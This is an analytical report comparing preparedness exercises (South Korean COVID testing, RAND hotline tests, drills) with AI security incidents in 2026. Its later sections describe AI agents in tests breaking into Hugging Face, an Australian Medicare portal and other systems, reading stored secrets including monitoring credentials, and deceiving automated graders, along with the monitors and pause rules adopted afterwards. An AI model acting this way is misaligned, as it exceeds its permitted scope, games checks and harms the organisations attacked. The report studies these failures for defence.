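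The government has been slower to publish its findings than Hallett recommended. Counted from the last day of live play, the recommended three months ended in late January 2026. That month, a minister told the House of Lords that a final phase on recovery would follow in the summer and the report in the winter, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The government can argue that the three months start only when the recovery phase ends, but other organisations would then have to wait more than a year to read in full what went wrong in September 2025.

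Ministers drew on the early findings for the UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026. In the accompanying announcement, *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, the government promised new services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, bigger stocks of testing equipment, and a review of the data that decision-makers need. Hallett had said that Britain should have built up testing, contact tracing and stockpiles, among other things, before 2020. She had also urged governments to keep the essential structure of their COVID-19 test and trace systems so that they could restore them quickly. The promises show that the government still sees work to do in these areas, but they don't prove that Pegasus exposed the same gaps again, because the strategy also draws on the Inquiry.

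The commitments come with funding, and the government intends to rebuild its capabilities by 2030. If it holds exercises every three years, the next one is due in 2028, when officials could test the testing services and still have time to fix them. The strategy also replaces the one from 2011, which officials were supposed to update after Cygnus but left in place for more than nine years.

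## Cases in which practice shortened a response

South Korea's disease control agency held a tabletop exercise on 17 December 2019 and within 18 days had acted on one of its main findings. HHS acted on none of the main findings from Crimson Contagion in the four and a half months after that exercise. The Korean case is probably the best evidence that an exercise saved time in the COVID-19 pandemic, although reforms from an earlier outbreak explain more of the country's speed.

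### An unknown pneumonia

*2019 Tabletop Exercise for Laboratory Diagnosis and Analyses of Unknown Disease Outbreaks* (2020) describes an exercise with 22 participants from the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC), including the head of its laboratory centre, outbreak investigators and laboratory analysts. The scenario took about three months to prepare. A family of four returns to Seoul from a tour of China. The father and grandfather die within days, colleagues and a nurse fall ill, and the hospital's tests find no known cause. Participants discussed how investigators would trace contacts and how the laboratories would identify the germ. In the script, analysts rule out known diseases, grow the virus in cells and sequence it. They recognise a new coronavirus 12 days after the samples arrive.

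The participants also discussed a quicker method, a pan-coronavirus PCR test. PCR copies a chosen piece of genetic material until there is enough to detect. A pan-coronavirus test copies a piece that all known coronaviruses share, so it can probably detect a new one, and sequencing the copied piece then shows which virus it is. Kim, Kang and colleagues report in *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency* that the exercise showed the need for such a test. They cite a version that other scientists published in 2008, so the agency only had to adapt a known technique.

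Two weeks later, Wuhan announced an outbreak of unexplained pneumonia. The table combines dates from Kim and colleagues, Taipei Times (2020), and Park, Kim and Lee's *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (2025). Taipei Times cites an undisclosed government document.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2019 | KCDC holds the exercise |
| 31 December | Wuhan announces the outbreak |
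| 4 January 2020 | KCDC has a testing method ready |
| 7 January | It takes samples from the first suspected patient, who tests negative |
| 12–13 January | China releases the virus's genome, and the World Health Organization shares a specific test |
| 20 January | KCDC confirms the first Korean case, one day after receiving the sample |
| 24 January | All 18 regional public laboratories are running the pan-coronavirus test |
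| 28 January | KCDC invites companies to submit test kits for emergency approval |
| 4 February | The drug regulator approves the first kit |
| 7 February | 47 medical institutions begin testing |
| 9 March | 118 institutions can run about 20,000 tests a day |

Sources differ on some of these dates. The document cited by Taipei Times puts the first tests of suspected patients on 9 January, two days later than Kim and colleagues do. *COVID-19 in South Korea* gives 7 February for the first approval.

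Lee Sang-won, who helped lead the exercise, told Taipei Times that it "helped us save much time", but he gave no figure. KCDC was ready nine days before anyone could download the World Health Organization's method. Kim and colleagues say the agency also added the pan-coronavirus test in response to reports that a new coronavirus was the suspected cause, so it might have had some of that head start without the exercise. Taipei Times also credits the exercise with KCDC's step-by-step procedure for identifying an unknown germ, but the agency had already set that up in 2018.

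The head start may not have made much difference to the first confirmed case either. The infected traveller reached Incheon airport on 19 January, six days after the specific test became available, and a good laboratory might have been able to use it by then. The pan-coronavirus test probably helped the regional laboratories more. They were all running it a week before they had all qualified to use the specific test, though they had to send positive samples to KCDC for sequencing.

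It was also partly luck that the scenario matched the real outbreak so closely, although SARS and MERS had given the agency good reason to worry about another coronavirus. If the new disease had been a haemorrhagic fever, the pan-coronavirus test would have been useless, but KCDC could still have used its general procedure, which covered those fevers too.

### Emergency approval after MERS

A few public laboratories can identify a virus, but testing thousands of people a day is a much bigger job. Private laboratories in South Korea could normally use only approved test kits, and no approved kit exists for a new disease. So when MERS infected 186 people in 2015, hospitals had to rely on products sold for research, and officials lost time working out whether laboratories could use them and which were accurate. By the time dozens of hospitals joined the testing in early June, the number of new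 patients was already falling.

After that outbreak, the government created an emergency procedure for approving tests and a standing group of officials and private experts. Officials first used the procedure for Zika in 2016. According to Park and colleagues, they took about 60 days to secure test kits, recruit private laboratories and begin testing in those laboratories. For COVID-19, the same work took 10 days.

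This saving is much larger than any that can be credited to the exercise, and it is measured by comparing how long the same task took on two occasions in the same country. Park and colleagues explain that officials could reuse the detailed procedures from Zika, and that both tests relied on PCR. South Korea also had companies that could make the kits. Other differences may have contributed, since officials probably worked with more urgency when a respiratory virus had already entered the country. Still, the most helpful practice seems to have been the real Zika emergency four years earlier.

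The reforms explain more of South Korea's speed than the exercise does. Without the reforms, KCDC would still have had its test in early January, and public laboratories could have tested up to 2,000 people a day, but hospitals would have had to wait until someone found a legal way to approve the kits. Without the exercise, large-scale testing might have started on the same day or a few days later. KCDC's early work may still have helped with approval, because the agency published its method on 29 January as a reference for manufacturers.

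The Japan Times (2022) likewise credits South Korea's overhaul after MERS with giving it an advantage. The country had made the changes that allowed it to test quickly, but not some of the larger and more expensive ones. *COVID-19 in South Korea* reports that many experts considered the preparations inadequate, partly because the country had not built specialised hospitals for infectious diseases.

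### Calling the health department

Researchers have also timed the much simpler step of a doctor reaching someone at the local health department who can deal with a dangerous infection. In a RAND pilot, only two of 19 American agencies met federal standards for handling such calls, according to HealthDay's *Local Health Agencies Faulted on Bioterror Response Times* (2005).

RAND repeated the test on a larger scale between May and October 2006. The health directors of 74 departments agreed to take part without warning their staff. Trained callers made 596 calls, some outside office hours, posing as doctors or nurses with an urgent case to report. They revealed that the call was a test as soon as they reached a trained public health professional.

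RAND's *Live Operators Crucial Factor for Public Health Department Disease-Reporting Hotlines* (2008) reports that 31% of the health departments met the 30-minute federal standard of the time on every call. Nearly 40% had at least one call that never got through to a professional. The average wait was 63 minutes, and the longest was almost 17 hours. *Improving and Enhancing Telephone-based Disease Surveillance Systems in Local Health Departments* (Dausey, Chandra and colleagues, 2007) gives a median wait of only eight minutes. The average and the median are both too favourable because they leave out the calls that failed completely.

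Before the calls began, 30 departments predicted that they would always meet the standard, and nine of them (30%) did. The rate for the whole sample was almost the same, so a department's confidence did not predict its performance. How prepared players feel after an exercise may therefore be a poor measure of how well it worked.

When a person rather than a machine answered the phone, the odds of reaching a professional within 30 minutes were about five times as high. Having a dedicated 24-hour line made no clear difference. A department can arrange for a person to answer without new legislation, for example by hiring an answering service or forwarding calls to the sheriff's dispatcher at night.

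Whether regular testing made departments faster is less certain. Dausey and colleagues interviewed the directors of five high-performing departments, and four said they regularly tested their systems and updated their call lists. But the researchers interviewed only good performers, so slow departments may have tested just as often. Four of the directors also said that state performance standards had prompted them to improve, and for one of them, part of the budget depended on results. Pressure to meet the standards may have mattered as much as the practice.

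### Practising the same call again

Health departments also run call-down drills, which time how quickly they can reach their own staff. Chicago Department of Public Health (2019) describes an automatic version that starts at six in the evening. The system tries each person's phone numbers and email addresses in turn, waiting three minutes before moving to the next, until the person confirms receipt. *Results of Medical Countermeasure Drills Among 72 Cities Readiness Initiative* (Jones, Neff and colleagues, 2012) describes a federal programme that made such timing routine. From 2008, 72 metropolitan areas had to hold three drills and use common measures for steps such as calling staff. The aim was to be able to give out medicines within 48 hours of an emergency.

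The Arizona Department of Health Services holds call-down drills every quarter and aims to have at least 90% of listed staff respond within an hour. It reported that its response rate rose from one quarter to the next, but a rise between two drills could easily be due to chance or to more people being near their phones for the second.

The Los Angeles County Department of Public Health ran three drills between November 2013 and July 2014 to test whether updating its emergency contact list would help. Staff began checking the list against current employee records a couple of weeks before each drill. An answer within an hour counted as a success, and a later one within a day counted as late. The drills were a sensible test of the list, but all three took place at around seven on a weekday evening, so they couldn't show who would answer in the middle of the night.

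Drills with actors test more of the response. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* describes 73 visits to American health facilities between January and June 2026 by actors pretending to have avian influenza. Staff isolated the patient in only 52 of the drills, and in those the median time from arrival to isolation was 11 minutes, against a target of 10. The clinician wore all the recommended protective equipment in only a quarter of the drills, so a facility could isolate a patient quickly and still let the infection spread.

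*No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* describes an earlier set of drills, held in New York in 2015 and 2016, that gives some idea of what helps. Participants named written protocols, staff training and good communication among their strengths. The researchers didn't collect the data needed to test whether these made anyone faster, but they cite a previous study in which thorough written procedures predicted better performance.

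### Feeling prepared

Research on larger health exercises relies much more on participants' opinions of them. A rapid review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found 15 studies that met its criteria among 353 search results and 86 studies from an earlier review by Skryabina and colleagues. One of the 15 drew lessons from 31 tabletops, using participants' self-evaluations, debriefings and after-action reports. These sources can help an organiser run a better exercise, but they can't show whether anybody later responded faster.

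The World Health Organization's pandemic tabletop is a typical case. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed they were better prepared afterwards. They may have been right, but they answered at the end of the exercise, before any emergency had tested them.

*Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, cites reports from countries that had practised together and believed this had improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. However, the countries were judging themselves, and their belief doesn't show how many days they saved. Participants also gave the exercises their lowest ratings for identifying key gaps, possibly because discussions miss the practical faults that Crimson Contagion's functional stage exposed.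 These ratings are some evidence against the view that tabletops are mainly good at finding problems.

*The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, a paper on a mass-casualty terrorist attack, claims only that finding gaps could lead to improvements. What happened after Exercise Cygnus supports that caution.

### What the successful cases have in common

The cases with the best evidence of saved time involved a narrow task. KCDC's laboratory staff had to identify a germ, and a health department had to get a caller through to the right person. With tasks this small, players can see exactly which step failed. The Korean agency used a narrow task again in at least one later exercise. *Implementation of Risk Communication Tabletop Exercise and Areas for Improvement* describes a tabletop for its spokesperson's office alone, in which a separate team questioned the office's plans.

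The people who practised would also do the real work, and they already had the authority for it. KCDC's laboratories could test suspected patients without asking the legislature, and by 2020 the regulator could legally approve test kits quickly. When the participants found a gap, a single organisation could usually fix it. They could also repeat the task in the next drill or in a real emergency.

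A handful of successes can't show that these features caused them, so treating the features as a recipe would be rash. The features may also be typical of easy problems. Reaching a duty officer faster is simpler than deciding whether to shut down a data centre, and practice may help much less with that decision, although a slow phone call would delay it too.

The table compares two of the AI exercises with these features.

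| Feature | CISA's two tabletops | RAND's Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Mostly: sharing information about an AI incident | No: advising on a response to a worldwide attack |
| People who would do the work | Partly: officials and company staff | Few of the 50 players |
| Authority already granted | Partly: companies may share information, but legal protection is uncertain | No: players doubted that the government could order shutdowns |
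| A gap that one body can repair | Partly: CISA could write a playbook but not change the law | A few, such as a list of contacts |
| Repetition | Once, with a draft playbook | Four runs with different players and no repairs in between |

CISA's exercises come closest to having all five features, and they are also the ones that led to a published plan. Intelligence Rising has been run many times, but most of its players would never do the jobs they were playing, and they left with nothing to fix before the next game. Drills inside AI companies could have all five.

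An agency such as CISA could copy the health department calls almost immediately. With the companies' consent, its callers could ring the emergency contacts at AI developers and cloud providers at different hours, report a fictional runaway agent, and record how long it took to reach someone with the power to disconnect a machine. If the calls went badly, each company could correct its contact list or hire someone to answer at night, and CISA could call again a month later.

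## The AI incidents of 2026 compared with the exercises

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June, and Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests dating back to April. Nobody had planned for these breaches, so responders had to rely on the alarms, contacts and powers they already had. The dates they recorded make it possible to compare real response times with what the games suggested.

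### Nine days to find the culprit

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test and went looking for the answers. OpenAI's technical report says that they reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's working systems between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that autonomous AI agents carried out the whole attack. The company had informed law enforcement but didn't know which model the agents used.

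OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, an alarm about other activity on OpenAI's research systems prompted an investigation. The following day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the public on 21 July.

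RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario gave its fictional investigators one week, which was a good guess. Hugging Face probably noticed the attack between 13 and 15 July, which would mean that attribution took five to seven days from detection. But the match is partly luck. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it says would normally take days, and still couldn't identify the culprit. The agents' owner did so, after an alarm about something else. If a criminal group had owned the agents, the search might have taken months.

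The two companies were in contact for three days before they compared evidence, and then they found the connection within a day. AI developers could agree to check their own tests whenever anyone reports an attack by unidentified agents. That would be a no-regret action, and here it might have saved most of the three days.

### Warnings before the attack

Attribution was the slowest step for Hugging Face, but OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier.

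| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent exchanging messages with others through a shared service, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no decision |
| 27 June | An alarm, which they traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken control of the shared service | They took it offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
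| 19 July | Another alarm, also linked to a cybersecurity test | They began stopping the tests that day |

If the alarm on 27 June counts as the first usable sign, the warning window before the attack on Hugging Face was 14 days and OpenAI took 22 days to stop the tests. The decision was the slowest of the six steps. Staff had found the source of the activity but didn't think the activity was serious enough to stop the test.

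An earlier stop might not have prevented the attack. Staff acted within hours on 5 July, but agents were back on the internet three days later. The incident response leaders had not yet understood that the agents were working together, so their repairs addressed only part of the problem.

Outsiders can't check much of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises for METR, with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decision on 27 June and the response from 19 July onwards.

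Robot Insurgency opens with an obvious emergency, so it leaves out the kind of judgement that OpenAI's on-call staff had to make in June. Their alarm about hacking came from a test of hacking ability, which would make it easy to dismiss. Anthropic had a similar problem in training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. European officials in a RAND exercise came closer to this difficulty when they argued about whether they were in a crisis.

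### From alarm to shutdown

The alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. Meanwhile, the agents moved through the company's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's timeline puts this at 14:43.

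OpenAI has since changed its rule for such alarms, as it explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alarms, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Had this rule applied on 19 July, the pause would have come at about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the secrets.

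The rule allows staff to act before they know what is happening, so a slow investigation no longer delays containment. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, and false alarms will interrupt legitimate research. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this doesn't show whether the engineer on duty would have stopped the test. OpenAI could run a surprise drill to see whether engineers act on such an alert.

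Shutting down every copy of the models took longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI's teams reported by 23 July that they had ended all work using that family of models, but they found another version running and shut it down on 29 July. In August the company was still developing a tool to find and stop tests across all its systems. RAND's players had wanted an inventory of vulnerable machines for much the same reason, and OpenAI's experience suggests that even the machines' owner may not have a complete one.

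### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and halted all cybersecurity tests the same day, including those run with outside partners. By the next day they had found three breaches, the earliest from April. They notified the affected organisations on 27 July and made the breaches public on 30 July. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

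Detection was the slowest step. The earliest breach went unnoticed for at least 85 days, while public disclosure came six days after discovery. Anthropic started looking only because a competitor had admitted to a breach, and OpenAI found its Australian breaches in a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. Reporting an incident can therefore help other companies detect their own breaches sooner. This is a stronger argument for the information sharing that CISA's players rehearsed than anything the tabletops produced.

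The fastest containment in any of these cases was automatic. During one of its tests, a Claude model uploaded a harmful package to a public software library. The library's security system removed it after about an hour, without anyone having to convene a meeting or work out who owned the agent, although 15 real systems had already run the package. Anthropic has since installed a monitor that can block a suspicious action in a test, then end the task, then alert a human.

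### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June (19 June in Australia). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days later (83 by Australian dates).

Documents a minister released in November show how the time was spent. The dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time.

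| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the moment agency staff saw it | About 35 hours |
| From then until staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September | About 4 days |
| From confirmation to taking the portal offline | Less than a day |

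The whole process took about 88 days, and 83 of them had passed before OpenAI sent the email. Detection was again the longest step. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have come to light if the company hadn't reported it. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first.

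OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 in the morning, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency checked that inbox once a day and didn't notice the message until the following afternoon. A test message like those RAND's callers used with American health departments could have revealed this weakness beforehand, as could a call to OpenAI asking whom it would contact in Australia.

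Nine days passed between the email and the first notice to the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. A ministerial adviser suggested telling the institute because people would ask when the institute had found out. This didn't delay containment, since the agency's executives had agreed four days earlier to take the portal offline. But the agency had rated the incident "low" in impact, and slow escalation would matter much more if a minister had to approve the response.

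OpenAI's next report to an Australian government was much faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that in autumn 2026 the company told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. Kwon attributed the speed to live monitoring during tests, and said OpenAI would now notify those affected even when it didn't fully understand what had happened. Like South Korea's faster virus testing after MERS, this improvement followed a real emergency rather than an exercise. But the 48-hour figure comes from OpenAI itself, and the company was under heavy public pressure by then.

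The Australian government is considering a legal duty to report AI security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A deadline that starts when a company learns of a breach would have addressed the 29 days OpenAI spent establishing the facts, but not the seven or eight weeks before it knew of the breach. Shortening that earlier period would take better monitoring.

### Did anyone use an exercise or a playbook?

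None of the accounts of these incidents appears to credit a tabletop exercise or drill with helping the response, and the companies' accounts don't mention CISA's playbook. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. After the Hugging Face attack, it decided to add triggers for escalating different kinds of AI misbehaviour, a list of the teams that must take part, and a clear statement of who can order a pause. These additions are sensible, but they suggest the plan had been too vague on these points.

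When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, they were blocked by the models' safeguards, which couldn't distinguish a defender's questions from an attacker's. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. Players at a tabletop could easily miss this problem, because they would probably say they would have AI examine the logs, and the facilitator would accept it. In a functional exercise, they would have to submit the logs and would discover the block.

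Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test such a model before an attack. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, gives the same advice and argues that most response playbooks are poorly suited to autonomous attackers because they are written for attackers who pause between phases, tire of failed attempts and leave genuine evidence. The agents did none of these reliably. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, partly because its staff couldn't tell leftover test code from real malware.

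### The companies did pause

In the 43 games of Intelligence Rising that its designers studied, no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. The real companies were more cautious, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model behind the Hugging Face attack on 25 July. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and had resumed most of it by the end of August.

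The training interruptions at OpenAI and Anthropic are modest evidence against the idea that competition always prevents a developer from slowing down. At the end of the game, the facilitators offered the choice to slow down to teams with a finished system that could win. The two companies interrupted training much earlier, after embarrassing failures, and at roughly the same time, so neither gave the other much of a lead. OpenAI had a further reason to pause because it had preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's rules class as critical.

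The time from the attack to OpenAI's announcement on 18 August is a poor measure of how quickly the company acted, because it may have made its decisions before publishing them. It paused some research work immediately after the incident, and it didn't say when the two weeks of paused training began.

### What RAND's players wanted and what existed

Smith and colleagues summarise the priorities of the Robot Insurgency players as rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. The table compares their longer list with the evidence from late 2026. Its assessments are interpretations, and governments may have secret capabilities.

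| What players wanted in 2025 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rapid analysis of attacks, including who owns an agent | Partly available: Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in hours but couldn't name the owner |
| A way to shut down selected machines together with companies | Available within OpenAI, though slow and incomplete; no sign of one for robots, vehicles or power plants |
| A way to attack a rogue AI agent | No public evidence |
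| Backup systems for essential services | Untested: the Medicare portal only held statistics, so the agency could simply switch it off |
| A back channel to Beijing | Announced on 25 September |
| Plans for informing the public | No sign of one in Australia, where officials worried that OpenAI would publish first |
| Communications that the AI could not have compromised | Missing at Hugging Face, where agents reached the internal messaging platform |

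The last item came up in only one of RAND's four sessions, but it was relevant at Hugging Face, where the agents gained access to a system that staff might have used to discuss how to remove them. A company can prepare for this with little effort by agreeing in advance on a separate way to talk, and a drill could test whether everyone knows how to use it.

The channel to Beijing is the clearest match with what the players requested. Axios reported in September 2026 that the American government had announced it, along with a continuing dialogue on AI, after a summit between Trump and Xi. It is unclear whether either government has used the channel. For several days in July, nobody knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the target had been a power grid, officials might have needed to speak to Beijing during those days, and we can't tell from the announcement how soon someone there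 would have answered.

No source says that RAND's exercises led to any of these changes. OpenAI and Anthropic attribute their new monitoring to the incidents. The players identified several real needs in advance, which supports the view that games help find gaps, but the companies began repairs only after a breach.

### How a takeoff would differ

OpenAI could end the attack on its systems by stopping its own tests, because the agents ran on computers it controlled. In Robot Insurgency, the agents have spread around the world and no owner can switch them off. The real agents also had narrow goals. OpenAI's agents were trying to get test answers, and Anthropic reports that its models never tried to copy themselves out of their test environments.

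The real agents were probably also easier to catch than the AIs in the exercises. OpenAI found that they sometimes tried to deceive the automated graders, but it saw little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. A more capable system might hide from people as well. The players in the AI Futures exercise whose tests missed the AI's power-seeking faced such a system, and real tests have already missed less subtle problems. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning that its models would misbehave this seriously.

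People might also respond faster in a takeoff because more would be at stake than in these incidents, which killed nobody and caused limited damage. An on-call engineer who knew that lives were at risk would be less likely to let a test continue. But greater urgency can't help until someone notices the danger, and in the Australian and Anthropic cases most of the delay came before then.

A delay of the same length would also do more harm if AI were advancing faster. OpenAI took 12 weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and that autumn Anthropic finished training two more models in about the same amount of time. In a takeoff, a government that learned of an incident 12 weeks late might be investigating a model its developer had already replaced with a more capable one.

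The measured delays may also understate typical delays, because they come only from breaches that somebody found. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents and was still reviewing tests dating back to November 2025. If the review has missed any breaches, the delays in finding them are still growing.
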